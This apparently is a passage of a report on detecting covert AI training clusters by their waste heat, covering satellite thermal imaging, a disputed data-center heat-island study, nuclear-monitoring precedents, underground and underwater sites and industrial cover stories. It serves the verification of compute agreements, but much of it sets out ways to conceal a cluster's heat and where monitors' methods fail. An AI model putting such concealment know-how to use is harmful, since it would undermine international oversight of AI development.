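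### A bitcoin mine in Texas

On December 16, 2025, SatVu released the thermal image of Rockdale mentioned earlier, which has 3.5-meter pixels. The company identified the site only as a bitcoin mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025) notes that Riot's mine is in Rockdale. According to SatVu (2025), rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct heat signatures, which show "which parts of the facility are active and which remain dormant."

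This is plausible at that pixel size. The transformers are useful because they provide evidence of activity independently of the coolers. A transformer that carries 100 MW typically turns about half a megawatt into heat, and its radiators have to be warm to shed that heat. An observer could therefore see signs of a heavy load even at a building whose fans are hidden in the walls.

But SatVu sells these images, and it published no temperatures, no date for the image, and no comparison with the site's electricity use. According to Space.com, the satellite most likely took the image in 2023, before HotSat-1 failed, so an image that SatVu describes as "near-real-time" was probably about two years old. A cold hall in it might have been empty, or its machines might have been off for an hour because electricity was expensive. If SatVu published the date, Riot's records could show which.

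### Landsat and drones

Friedland and Holloway, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used free Landsat 8 images instead. Their poster for HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team, shows the QTS Atlanta 1 data center in thermal data from January to June 2022. The data center appears warmer than the surrounding infrastructure, which they take as a sign of the heat it emits. They describe the work as exploratory and plan to follow several sites over time. The image is weak evidence because Landsat usually passes over in the morning sun, which could also warm the roof, and the poster includes no warehouse with a similar roof for comparison.

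A thermal camera on a drone avoids the problem of coarse pixels. Each pixel of a small thermal camera typically covers a thousandth of a radian, which is 10 centimeters from a height of 100 meters. A one-meter fan spans ten pixels, and an operator can check a whole row of coolers in one flight. But the operator has to get close to the site, so drones are more useful to an inspector who already has access than to a monitor searching a foreign country.

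### The "data heat island"

Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) claim in *The data heat island effect* that data centers all over the world warm the land for kilometers around them. If they are right, searching would be much easier, because free satellite images could reveal the warm patch even with pixels far too coarse to show a cooler.

They used surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024, measured by MODIS, an instrument on two NASA satellites, and processed onto a 500-meter grid. From a database of more than 11,000 data centers, they selected the 8,472 outside dense urban areas. Removing bad data left about 6,700. For each site they calculated

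temperature change = average for one month − average for the preceding months

usually with a baseline of 60 months, after removing the effect of the seasons. They then lined up all the sites by the month in which each started operating.

The average temperature near the data centers rose by 2.07 °C when operations began, with increases ranging from 0.3 °C to 9.1 °C. Warming of 1 °C extended 4.5 kilometers from the data centers, and the effect was detectable up to 10 kilometers away. Marinoni and colleagues count 343 million people living within 10 kilometers.

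The paper has not been peer reviewed, as Rogelberg (2026) noted in her *Fortune* article, *Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures*. She also reported the main criticism, that any new building on empty land would warm the surface. Marinoni said there are still big gaps in what people know about the effects of data centers, according to CP24's *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centres* (2026). His caution is fair, but it does not answer the criticism about new buildings.

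### Waste heat is too weak to explain it

An energy balance shows whether waste heat could cause the warming. Suppose a data center rejects 100 MW and all of it somehow goes into the ground within a certain distance. According to Andy Masley, a blogger who critiqued the study, a surface loses at least 10 more watts per square meter for each degree it warms. Dividing the heat by the area and then by 10 gives the largest possible warming.

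| Distance from the site | Area of the circle | 100 MW spread evenly | Largest possible warming | Warming in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 km | 8 km² | 12.4 W/m² | 1.2 °C | about 1.5 °C |
| 4.5 km | 64 km² | 1.6 W/m² | 0.16 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 7 km | 154 km² | 0.65 W/m² | 0.06 °C | about 0.6 °C |
| 10 km | 314 km² | 0.32 W/m² | 0.03 °C | limit of the effect |

The table gives the study's temperatures at the edge of each circle. The ground closer in was warmer, so the real gap is larger. To warm the ground by 1 °C out to 4.5 kilometers, a data center would have to reject at least 640 MW of heat and lose none of it to the wind. Masley estimates that only 2–5% of the heat would reach the ground within 1.6 kilometers, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

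Most of the data centers in the study were also much smaller than 100 MW. *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, says they were mostly sites of around 10 to 20 MW that predate the AI boom. At 15 MW, the possible warming at 4.5 kilometers is about 0.02 °C, one-fortieth of what the study reports. The Uptime Institute serves the data center industry and has an interest in the question, but the warming from a site of a given size can be calculated independently.

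### New roofs, or an error in the data

Masley's explanation is that the satellite measured new roofs and pavement, which the sun heats far more than grass. A 500-meter pixel covers 250,000 square meters, so if a builder replaces 25,000 square meters of grass with surfaces 20 °C warmer, the average for the pixel rises by

20 °C × 25,000 ÷ 250,000 = 2 °C

Covering 112,500 square meters, less than half of the pixel, would produce the extreme value of 9 °C. Clearing land to bare, dry soil has a similar effect, because plants cool the surface by evaporating water. Roads, warehouses and housing are often built near a data center, which could explain why the warming fades gradually over several kilometers.

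Marinoni and colleagues excluded dense urban areas to avoid interference from other human activities. This may have made the problem worse, because a data center outside a city usually replaces vegetation, while one in a city often replaces another building.

Construction does not explain the timing of the warming, however. A building site changes over a year or more, so its temperature should rise before the opening, but the study shows almost all the warming when operations start. Masley first thought that roofs and parking lots might be added at the end of construction. He dropped the idea about roofs after readers who knew more about buildings objected, and he now calls the sudden jump a "deep mystery."

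Waste heat does not explain the jump either. Operators fill a data center with servers over months or years, as both Masley and Judge point out, but the study finds a rise of 2.03 to 2.12 °C in the month of opening, whichever baseline it uses. Inaccurate opening dates would not explain the sudden rise, because averaging thousands of sites whose dates are off by several months would turn a real jump into a slope.

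The spread of the results is also suspicious. A site's monthly surface temperature easily varies by 1 °C from year to year. If every site had warmed by 2 °C on top of this random variation, about 150 of the 6,700 sites should still have looked cooler than before, but the study reports none. Some of the pattern may therefore come from how the researchers filtered or combined the data, though settling this would require the results for individual sites.

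A better study would pair each data center with a new warehouse of similar size in the same region and calculate

effect of operation = change at the data center − change at the warehouse

If the data center's pixel warmed by 2.1 °C and the warehouse's by 2.0 °C, operation would account for only 0.1 °C. Night images would also help isolate the heat from operation. No satellite study with control sites like the warehouse seems to have appeared yet. Until one does, the heat-island result is no reason to expect coarse thermal images to find a hidden data center, since the same search would also flag every new warehouse if Masley is right.

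### What the air does downwind

Data centers warm the air close by. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes the first direct measurements of this warming. David Sailor and two colleagues took them around four sites in the Phoenix area, ranging from a 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus. Between June and October 2025, they drove cars with fast-response temperature sensors upwind and downwind of each site at the same time.

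*Data Center Waste Heat as an Emerging Urban Thermal Hazard* (Sailor, Samareh Abolhassani and Martin, 2026) reports that the air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than the air upwind, and at most 2.2 °C warmer. The difference was detectable up to about 500 meters from the edge of the site. Measurements from the upwind cars control for the weather but not for the buildings themselves, since air also warms as it crosses a hot parking lot.

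These numbers fit the physics. If a 3-meter-per-second wind carries 100 MW of heat away in a layer of air 500 meters wide and 50 meters deep, about 90 tonnes of air pass each second, and the heat warms that air by 1.1 °C. After the air mixes into a layer 3 kilometers wide and 500 meters deep, the rise is only 0.02 °C. Neighbors can feel the heat for a few streets, but a satellite measures only the temperature of the ground, which warms less than the air just above it.

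### Uranium plants and plutonium reactors

Nuclear monitors have faced a similar problem for much longer. Zhang and von Hippel (2000) asked in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* whether satellites could confirm that states had stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The uranium came mostly from gaseous-diffusion plants, where compressors repeatedly pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers to separate its lighter atoms from the heavier ones.

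These plants resemble data centers because more than 90% of their electricity became heat. Making 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, requires about 5,000 units of enrichment work. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that producing this amount each year would take an average of 1.5 MW. The Portsmouth plant in Ohio had a capacity of 8.3 million units a year, so at full output it would have used about 2.5 GW, more than Colossus 2 uses now.

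Zhang and von Hippel found that Landsat-5 could detect the warm roofs of large operating diffusion plants. The satellite's thermal pixels were 120 meters wide, and it could measure temperature differences of 0.5 to 1 °C. The plants' buildings were large enough to show up at this resolution. One of Portsmouth's three main buildings measured 444 by 296 meters, enough to cover about nine pixels. The Russian diffusion halls were up to 1,200 meters long but only 50 to 70 meters wide, which is narrower than one pixel, so a roof 10 °C warmer than its surroundings would have appeared only about 4 to 6 °C warmer in the image.

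The same test may not work for data centers. Diffusion plants had to keep their equipment hot because the uranium compound inside is solid at room temperature and normal pressure, and some of that heat escaped through the roof. Data center operators keep their halls much cooler and send nearly all the heat to outdoor coolers. A monitor would have to look for these warm coolers, which cover far less ground than Portsmouth's roofs did.

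Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, also studied archived Landsat-5 images of Portsmouth to judge how useful they would be for monitoring a production ban. Both studies tested the method on a plant whose location and purpose were public. In a companion report, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants are Not Operating*, Zhang and von Hippel conclude that satellites can show whether a large plant is running "in the absence of significant concealment efforts," a condition that a monitor of secret data centers could not assume.

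For reactors with cooling towers, Zhang and von Hippel relied on ordinary photographs of vapor. An American Corona spy satellite photographed the Siberian site of Tomsk-7 on September 15, 1971, with a resolution of about 1.8 meters. The image shows 14 cooling towers, some with vapor clearly visible above them. The towers probably served two plutonium reactors with a combined heat output of 3,100 MW. Each tower could reject about 200 to 250 MW, roughly as much heat as a data center with 100,000 H100 chips produces.

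Those towers had openings about 30 meters wide and released all their heat in a few thick plumes of moist air. A data center usually spreads the same heat over dozens or hundreds of smaller fans, and dry coolers release no vapor. Some smaller reactors are more like data centers in this respect. Pakistan's Khushab reactor, for example, had an estimated output of 40 to 70 MW and cooling towers with fans. But the photograph of Tomsk-7 does not show how well analysts could judge a site of that size.

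Nuclear monitors also had more time. Producing a practical concentration of plutonium in a reactor takes at least several weeks, so Zhang and von Hippel considered a satellite pass every few days adequate. An AI cluster can break a limit much faster. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 28 hours, which could easily fall between two clear images. A monitor might still detect the site during other work, because owners rarely want to leave expensive chips idle.

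### Warm water from power stations

Satellites have also tracked warm-water discharges for decades. *Application of satellite infrared data for mapping of thermal plume contamination* (Ahn, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2006) studied the 5,900 MW Younggwang nuclear power station on the west coast of South Korea. It combined Landsat images, which show the plume's shape, with coarser images from American weather satellites for 1985 to 2003.

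Thermal images showed warm water 70 to 100 kilometers south of the outfall during the summer monsoon and 50 to 70 kilometers to the northwest in winter. It was about 2 °C warmer than the surrounding sea in summer and 2 to 4 °C warmer in winter. At the plant, the cooling water had warmed by 6 to 9 °C.

The same kind of energy balance gives a rough estimate of the plume's width. A nuclear station rejects about twice as much heat as it produces in electricity, or about 12 GW here. A sea surface 2 °C above its natural temperature loses very roughly 80 extra watts per square meter, so 12 GW could keep about 150 square kilometers that warm. A plume 100 kilometers long could therefore average only about 1.5 kilometers wide. Some of the warm water may have come from the tidal flats instead. Ahn and colleagues found that the flats were up to 8.5 °C warmer than the open sea during rising tides, and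 they suggest that the ebb may have carried this sun-warmed water offshore.

The Younggwang results are good evidence that satellites can detect a very large discharge at the surface, but a 100 MW data center would release less than a hundredth as much heat. Detecting a smaller plume requires knowing how warm the water would be without it. *Study on the distribution characteristics of warm drainage* uses thermal images taken before the first reactor started as this baseline for a nuclear plant in Fujian, China. A monitor could often do the same for a suspected data center because Landsat's archive goes back decades, but would first have to decide which stretch of coast to examine.

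Analysts still use simpler signs, such as steam. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, concluded that a new Chinese plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel had probably started operating, because satellite images had shown periodic steam from equipment next to it since January. Here too, the analyst already knew about the plant and was watching for it to start.

### Searching without an address

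This evidence supports using heat to check whether a large, known site is running. It is strong for diffusion plants and big reactors, but for data centers it consists mostly of SatVu's image and the physics of warm coolers, so a published comparison of a site's thermal images with its electricity records would be valuable. No one has yet shown that heat alone can reveal an unknown data center.

Satellites do search the world for other hot sites. The poster on HAQAST's website also describes VIIRS Nightfire, a Colorado School of Mines system that uses night infrared images from weather satellites to monitor more than 20,000 gas flares and other hot sources. Its pixels are about 750 meters wide, but it can detect much smaller flames because they are so hot. At a wavelength of 4 micrometers, one square meter of a perfect emitter at 1,500 °C gives off as much radiation as 24,000 square meters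 of ground at 27 °C, so ten square meters would brighten a whole pixel by about 40%.

The 17 MW of coolers in the earlier example would brighten the same pixel by less than 0.1%. Even if the coolers for 1.5 GW were all in one pixel, they would brighten it by only about 6%, as much as if the ground were 1.5 °C warmer. The coolers of the largest AI data center could therefore be mistaken for a patch of warm pavement, whereas a flare stands out from everything around it at night.

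## Could the heat go into rock, groundwater or the sea unnoticed?

A data center produces the same amount of heat when it is buried or submerged, but releases it in a different place. A buried site that uses 100 MW must still release nearly all of that power as heat into the air or a body of water, because the surrounding rock absorbs heat very slowly. A large river or a fast coastal current can carry 100 MW away without warming enough for a satellite to measure. In that case, monitors would have to look for the tunnels, pipes and cables that connect the site to the outside, and for the work of installing them.

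### How long rock or water can store the heat

The time that a store of rock or water can absorb a site's heat is

storage time = volume × heat capacity × temperature rise ÷ heat

A cubic meter of typical hard rock takes up about 2.2 megajoules for each degree it warms, and a cubic meter of water takes up 4.18. For a million cubic meters, a rise of 10 °C and 100 MW of heat, this gives

rock: 10^6 × 2.2 × 10^6 × 10 ÷ 10^8 = 220,000 seconds, or 2.5 days

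water: 10^6 × 4.18 × 10^6 × 10 ÷ 10^8 = 418,000 seconds, or 4.8 days

A year's heat would warm 143 million cubic meters of rock by 10 °C, a cube about 520 meters on each side. A heat store could absorb the heat for a few days, but the site would then have to reject more than 100 MW to cool the store. The average heat rejected over a month would hardly change, so a store could hide the heat from a single observation more easily than from a series of them.

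Rock does much worse than this in practice, because the heat has to spread through it first. It does so by diffusion, the process that the National Academies describe for heat flow underground. The distance it covers grows only with the square root of time:

distance ≈ √(diffusivity × time)

Hard rock has a thermal diffusivity of about 1.4 × 10^-6 square meters per second, so heat travels about 6.5 meters in a year. As the rock next to the walls warms up, heat flows into it more slowly. The table shows this effect for a tunnel 10 meters wide whose walls stay 30 °C above the rock's original temperature.

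| Time since the heat was turned on | Heat entering the rock, per meter of tunnel | Tunnel needed for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 4.9 kW | 20 km |
| One month | 1.1 kW | 90 km |
| One year | 0.47 kW | 210 km |
| Ten years | 0.27 kW | 370 km |

Slow conduction also keeps the ground above a deep facility cool. Heat would take roughly 80 years to reach the surface from a depth of 60 meters. A thermal image of an ordinary-looking hillside therefore can't show what is underneath, and an analyst would have to search for the outlet instead.

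### Data centers in mines and bedrock

The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in western Norway has such an outlet. It occupies a former olivine mine, 700 meters inside a mountain and 60 meters below sea level. According to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), a reprint of a trade-press article, customers are using 80 MW of its capacity. Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund* gave a figure of 10 MW at an earlier stage.

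The heat goes into a fjord 500 meters deep. Twelve heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each, or 90 MW in total, transfer it from the data center's own water to seawater. That total is close to the 92 MW the site would reject with 80 MW of computing and its guaranteed PUE of 1.15. If the seawater warms by 10 °C, the flow is about 2.2 cubic meters a second.

Welt der Wunder describes the water leaving the mine as slightly heated. The water comes from deep in the fjord at about 8 °C all year, so after warming by 10 °C it might be close to the temperature of the surface water in summer, but it should be noticeably warmer in winter. A thermal image of the outfall would be a useful public test, because the site's location and approximate power are known.

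Lefdal's commercial director says the data center is "hidden" from its neighbors, and little of it is visible except an entrance in the rock face. But it is connected to the regional 132-kilovolt grid, and trucks have to bring in every rack. The site was never a secret, so it offers no evidence on whether analysts would have found it.

Buildings can also take some of the heat. Area Development's *Peek a Boo Data Centers* (2025) describes a data center in the bedrock under Helsinki that heats thousands of homes. Fortune (2015) reported that Alibaba's cloud division planned to heat nearby buildings with warm water from its data center by Qiandao Lake, to avoid returning that water to the lake. Homes need little heating in summer, so a site that runs all year needs a second outlet for its heat. Lefdal plans to send warm water to a salmon hatchery, but expects this to reuse only 20–25% of its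 heat.

### What gives underground works away

*Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999), a report for the Pentagon's research agency, reviewed ways to examine underground sites from a distance and found no single method that would suffice. Satellites can help locate tunnel entrances and vents, but they don't readily show what a facility is for. Most other sensors have to be close. The report estimates that a sensor could monitor a power line from about 100 meters away and detect the vibration of machinery from a kilometer at most.

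One of their ideas is to look for the shimmer that hot air from a vent causes in the scenery behind it by bending light. Their example is a plume 3 meters thick and 30 °C warmer than the surrounding air, seen from 3 kilometers away against hills 7 kilometers beyond it. With a realistic refractive index for air, their formula puts the shimmer at about 20 times the smallest detail a 6-centimeter lens can resolve. Seen from above, the plume has the ground only a few meters behind it, so the shimmer is smaller. For a satellite 500 kilometers up with a mirror as wide as Hubble's, it would be about a hundredth of the smallest resolvable detail. The method would therefore suit an observer on the ground with a view of the vent.

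North Korea's tunnels under the border with South Korea show how hard underground sites can be to find. Hundreds of soldiers and specialists drilled, listened for vibrations and studied aerial photographs, and found four tunnels between 1974 and 1990. Defectors' accounts suggest that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the end of the 1970s. Happer and his colleagues attribute the discoveries mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. A 100 MW data center should be easier to find, because those tunnels needed hardly any power or cooling.

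Satellites can reveal a lot about construction, as they have at Iran's nuclear sites. Images had long shown the ventilation infrastructure at Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, according to Israel Hayom's *Satellite images reveal Iran attempting to regain access to Fordo nuclear facility* (2025). American bombs entered the plant through ventilation shafts in June 2025.

Analysts have also followed a newer tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near the Natanz enrichment plant. Experts at the James Martin Center used the size of the spoil piles (heaps of excavated rock) and other satellite data to estimate that Iran was building 80 to 100 meters below the surface, according to an Associated Press story carried by UNB. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes water flowing steadily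 from one entrance and a spoil pile that changed shape as work continued.

The same institute doubted that one probable ventilation shaft and the visible power lines could support uranium enrichment inside, according to The Jerusalem Post. This reasoning would apply even more strongly to an air-cooled data center. The entrances at Pickaxe Mountain are 6 meters wide and 8 meters high. Air leaving through one of them at 15 meters a second, 20 °C warmer than it came in, would carry about 17 MW of heat. A 100 MW site would need six such openings for exhaust and about as many for intake.

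Water needs far less space. Removing 100 MW with a 10 °C rise takes 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, which fits through a single pipe about 1.2 meters wide. A mountain without large vents could therefore still contain a big data center if a river, lake or coast is within reach, so a monitor would have to inspect the water too.

The excavation for a new facility would be hard to miss. Lefdal has 120,000 square meters of space, with 200 MW assigned to its first two phases. At that ratio, 100 MW takes about 60,000 square meters, and halls 12 meters high would mean removing 720,000 cubic meters of rock. Rock takes up roughly 50% more space once broken, so it would form a pile 10 meters high covering 11 hectares. Denser racks would need less room, and an old mine might need almost no digging.

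Satellite images that show digging may not reveal what the tunnels are for. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* says that Iran has reportedly never answered the International Atomic Energy Agency's requests for information about Pickaxe Mountain and access to it. Analysts have watched the site for years and still don't know its purpose for certain.

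### Rivers and aquifers

The earlier formula for cooling water also gives the warming of a river once a site's heat has mixed through it.

| River flow | Rise from 100 MW |
|---|---|
| 1 m³/s | 24 °C |
| 10 m³/s | 2.4 °C |
| 100 m³/s | 0.24 °C |
| 1,000 m³/s | 0.02 °C |

Satellites are poorly suited to detecting the warming at either end of this table. A river of 10 cubic meters a second warms noticeably but may be only 20 meters wide, a fraction of a Landsat pixel, while one of 1,000 cubic meters a second may be wide enough to fill several pixels but barely warms.

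The discharge forms a warmer streak along the bank before it mixes with the whole river. Once the streak has cooled to 1 °C above the river, it carries 24 cubic meters of water a second. In water 3 meters deep that moves at half a meter a second, it would be 16 meters wide. HotSat-2's pixels are small enough to show a streak of that width, but its camera may not be sensitive enough to detect a 1 °C difference. Thermometers in the water upstream and downstream of a suspected outfall would do much better, and they could detect even the 0.24 °C rise if both took readings over several days. If the river crosses a border, the country downstream might also be able to measure the warming.

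An aquifer, a layer of ground that holds water in its pores, has more volume than most lakes but little flow. Even at a fast rate of one meter a day, groundwater moving through a layer 20 meters thick and a kilometer wide amounts to 0.23 cubic meters a second. Warming that flow by 10 °C would remove less than 10 MW. The rest of a 100 MW site's heat would build up around the wells. If none of it escaped, in a year it would warm about 6 square kilometers of the layer by 10 °C, and the intake wells would start to draw warm water.

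The surface might stay cool for a decade or more, so thermal satellites would be of little use. But even a productive well rarely yields more than 100 liters a second, so the site would need at least 24 wells to pump water out and about as many to return it. Photographs could show the drilling, and an inspector could measure the warming in nearby wells.

### Lakes and the conjecture about Beijing

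A lake keeps the heat until its surface loses it to the air. At the rate used earlier for the sea, each square meter loses about 40 extra watts for every degree it warms. For 100 MW, therefore,

warm area × temperature rise = 100 MW ÷ 40 W/m² per °C = 2.5 square kilometers × 1 °C

A heat output of 100 MW could keep 2.5 square kilometers of water surface 1 °C warmer, or half that area 2 °C warmer. In a big lake, the average warming would be too small to notice. China Services Info's *Lake water tames data center heat* describes a data center in Hunan with over 3,800 racks that uses cold water from Dongjiang Lake, which covers 160 square kilometers. Spread over the whole lake, 100 MW would warm the surface by less than 0.02 °C, although the water near an outfall could be much warmer.

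Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, has suggested that a military complex in southwest Beijing could provide cover for a large AI campus, and that nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the computers and mask their heat "to a degree." *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, published in his newsletter, the China-Russia Report, starts from a *Financial Times* report about the complex, which covers about 1,500 acres. Webster writes that his own preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

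The evidence for underground construction is firmer, though incomplete. Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* cites Renny Babiarz, a former American government imagery analyst, who counted at least 100 cranes over five square kilometers and saw signs of several connected underground facilities. He said a full assessment would need more data. Hsu Yen-chi, a Taiwanese researcher quoted by Taiwan News, questioned whether the area suits bunkers and thought it might be an administrative or training site.

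A small lake would not hide the heat well. Discharging 100 MW into a lake of one square kilometer would keep its whole surface about 2.5 °C warmer than similar lakes nearby, which Landsat could measure. Beijing's lakes also freeze in winter. Open water in freezing air loses perhaps 150 to 200 watts per square meter, so the same heat could keep half a square kilometer or more free of ice, which an ordinary photograph would show. Analysts could compare recent winter images of Qinglong Lake with archived ones from before construction began in 2024. An unusual lack of ice would justify a closer look. Normal ice would be evidence against a discharge of this size, but not against a data center that rejects its heat elsewhere.

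### Underwater data centers so far

Submerging the computers removes the need for outdoor coolers and most of the pipes. In September 2026, Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser asked whether a state could train a frontier AI model underwater without being detected. The underwater data centers they list are tiny by AI standards.

| Project | Depth | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Natick, phase 1, California | 11 m | one rack | ran for four months in 2015 |
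| Microsoft Natick, phase 2, Orkney | 36 m | 0.24 MW | ran from 2018 to 2020; project ended in 2024 |
| Highlander, Hainan | about 35 m | unclear | two commercial modules, about 800 servers |
| Highlander, Shanghai | only partly submerged | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned | operating since May 2026 |
| Subsea Cloud, Washington State | 9 m | about 1 MW | announced, with no independent confirmation |
| NetworkOcean, San Francisco Bay | just below the surface | 0.5 MW | announced, not deployed |

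The owners report very little warming. Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* quotes Microsoft's finding that water meters downstream of a Natick pod would be a few thousandths of a degree warmer at most. This is consistent with the pod's size, since 240 kilowatts would warm a current flowing past its 12.2-by-2.8-meter side at half a meter a second by about 0.004 °C. Highlander's subsidiary Hailanyun says a test pod in the Pearl River warmed the water around it by less than one degree.

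Teague and his coauthors estimate that a training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 MW, or 65 to 87 times as much as the Shanghai site does now. At 2 MW per pod, the cluster would need 75 to 100 pods, which would occupy 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed if their centers were 15 to 30 meters apart.

Cooling would be feasible, and so would power, since existing submarine cables carry far more electricity than the pods would need. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Some faults only require a restart, but others require someone to clean or reconnect an optical cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod.

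### How much the sea would warm

Teague and his coauthors calculate how fast the current must be to keep the warming below 0.3 °C, which they take as the natural variation of the sea surface in its steadier regions:

current speed = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise × width × depth)

200 MW ÷ (4.0 MJ/m³ per °C × 0.3 °C × 100 m × 10 m) = 0.17 meters per second

They say coastal currents are usually much faster than this, and conclude that thermal detection is unlikely along most open coasts. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the heat mixes evenly through a slab of water 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep. Other plausible dimensions give quite different speeds for the same 200 MW.

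| Width of warmed water | Depth of warmed water | Current for a 0.3 °C rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2 m | 0.83 m/s |
| 100 m | 10 m | 0.17 m/s |
| 300 m | 10 m | 0.06 m/s |
| 100 m | 35 m | 0.05 m/s |

If the warm water rose and spread in a thin layer, it would warm the surface by more than 0.3 °C even in a fairly strong current. But water from a pod 35 meters down mixes with cooler water on the way up. The usual formula for a warm plume in still water of uniform temperature gives a warming of about 0.1 °C above a single 2 MW pod. In summer, the sea often has a warm layer on top, and slightly warmed deep water may stop beneath it because it is still colder and denser. The surface would then not warm detectably, so the choice of a 10-meter summer layer probably overstates the signal.

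Assuming a steady current, by contrast, can understate the warming, because tidal currents slow down and reverse several times a day. If the water above the smallest cluster stood still for an hour, 200 MW would warm its top 10 meters by about 1 °C. A satellite could detect this only if it passed over at the right time and the sky was clear.

The limit of 0.3 °C is also debatable. An analyst would compare the water above a suspected site with the water next to it, and repeated images could reveal a smaller difference if it always appeared in the same place. However, coastal water varies in temperature from place to place, and a warm patch 100 meters wide is only one Landsat pixel. The figure of 0.17 meters a second is therefore not a sharp boundary, but the conclusion that heat is a weak clue on an open coast seems right.

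The same formula gives a much stronger signal in calm water. For 150 MW, a cluster 300 meters wide and a drift of 5 millimeters a second, the water warms by 0.7 °C if the heat mixes through 35 meters, and by 2.4 °C if it stays in the top 10 meters. These estimates are low because they use the smaller power and the widest cluster. With 200 MW and a width of 100 meters, the top 10 meters would warm by almost 10 °C.

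The warm water could also cover a large area, roughly 150 Landsat pixels, because at 2.4 °C the surface would cool only over about 5 kilometers of drift. In a small lake, the water would circulate back past the pods and warm further. Uneven mixing wouldn't hide the heat there, since all of it must eventually leave through the surface. Thermal images would therefore work best over a sheltered bay or lake, although construction may be easier to conceal there.

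### Sound, ships and cables

Operating pods would also make noise. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and his coauthors estimate that a whole cluster would be quieter than a single offshore wind turbine. They use a working range of 5 to 20 kilometers for detecting it with a sonobuoy, a floating microphone dropped into the sea. But their estimate of the noise level could be off by 15 decibels either way, which alone changes the range in their formula by a factor of ten.

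The US Navy's network for detecting submarines by sound would help little, because it relies on sound traveling through a deep layer of the ocean, and the pods lie in shallow water. A monitor would probably have to place sensors within 22 kilometers of the coast, inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms make noise at the same frequencies, so the monitor would probably need an underwater drone with sonar to confirm that the source is a data center. An agreement would need to permit such surveys explicitly.

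Photographs and radar can't show a pod 35 meters down, but they can show the ships and shipyards used to build the site. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need pressure-resistant hulls like a pod's. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables a site of this size needs. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find those that switch their transmitters off.

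Teague and his coauthors conclude that construction and maintenance would reveal more than the heat would. Their evidence on construction is convincing as long as someone is watching at the time. A state could have laid the cable before an agreement took effect, or as part of a commercial project that looked no different. Maintenance would be visible for longer, because broken equipment forces ships to return. A state could reduce the visits by installing many spare chips and connections, but it would spend more money and lose computing time.

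They think an underwater site is less likely than an underground one, because technicians underground can walk up to a broken server. They consider ordinary industrial buildings easier still, because the equipment can arrive in normal deliveries and nobody would wonder why people work there.

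## Could the cooling be disguised as another industry or split among small sites?

An operator could explain the heat away rather than hide it from sensors, by claiming that the site is a bitcoin mine or a chemical plant. Most such cover stories would leave something for a monitor to notice. The exception is an ordinary commercial data center, which can use the same cooling equipment as an AI site for a similar load. Splitting a cluster among small sites makes each site's coolers harder to tell from those of a hospital or an office, though it does not reduce the total heat.

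### What a cover story has to explain

A cover story has to account for a site's megawatts, its outdoor equipment and its hours of operation. A monitor who knows what the claimed business normally needs can calculate

unexplained heat = estimated heat − heat expected from the claimed business

Suppose a site's cooling equipment implies that it rejects 140 MW of heat, and this estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4, the same margin of error as Epoch AI's estimates of IT power. The site then probably rejects at least 100 MW. If the claimed business should reject 40 MW, at least 60 MW is unexplained. If it should reject 110 MW, the business alone could account for the estimate. A small cluster can therefore be hidden within the margin of error at a large business's site, but a large cluster needs a cover business of roughly its own size.

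### Bitcoin mines

An immersion-cooled cryptocurrency mine would be a plausible cover because it can have the same dry coolers as an AI site. Large mines are also common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, including some as large as 500 MW.

Chillers and long rows of generators would look out of place at a cryptocurrency mine. Operating hours are a weaker clue than they seem, because AI sites may also shut down when electricity is scarce. According to Epoch AI, AI developers that badly need power could agree to cut a site's load sharply for 1–5% of the time, about 90 to 440 hours a year, to get a grid connection they would not otherwise get.

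The mine's earnings provide a check that does not depend on heat. A 100 MW mine can power about 28,600 machines that draw 3.5 kilowatts each. If each machine makes 2 × 10^14 attempts a second and all the world's miners make 10^21, the mine makes 0.57% of the attempts and should earn about 2.6 of the 450 new bitcoins that the network issues each day. An owner who earns far less is either leaving machines idle or using the power for something else.

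### Factories

An aluminum smelter would be a poor cover for a data center because smelters don't have rows of coolers. Its deliveries would also be too small for the power it used. A 300 MW smelter makes about 570 tonnes of aluminum a day from roughly 1,100 tonnes of aluminum oxide. If 100 MW of that power went to computers instead, the smelter would make 190 tonnes less aluminum a day and need about 15 fewer truckloads of oxide, at 25 tonnes per truck.

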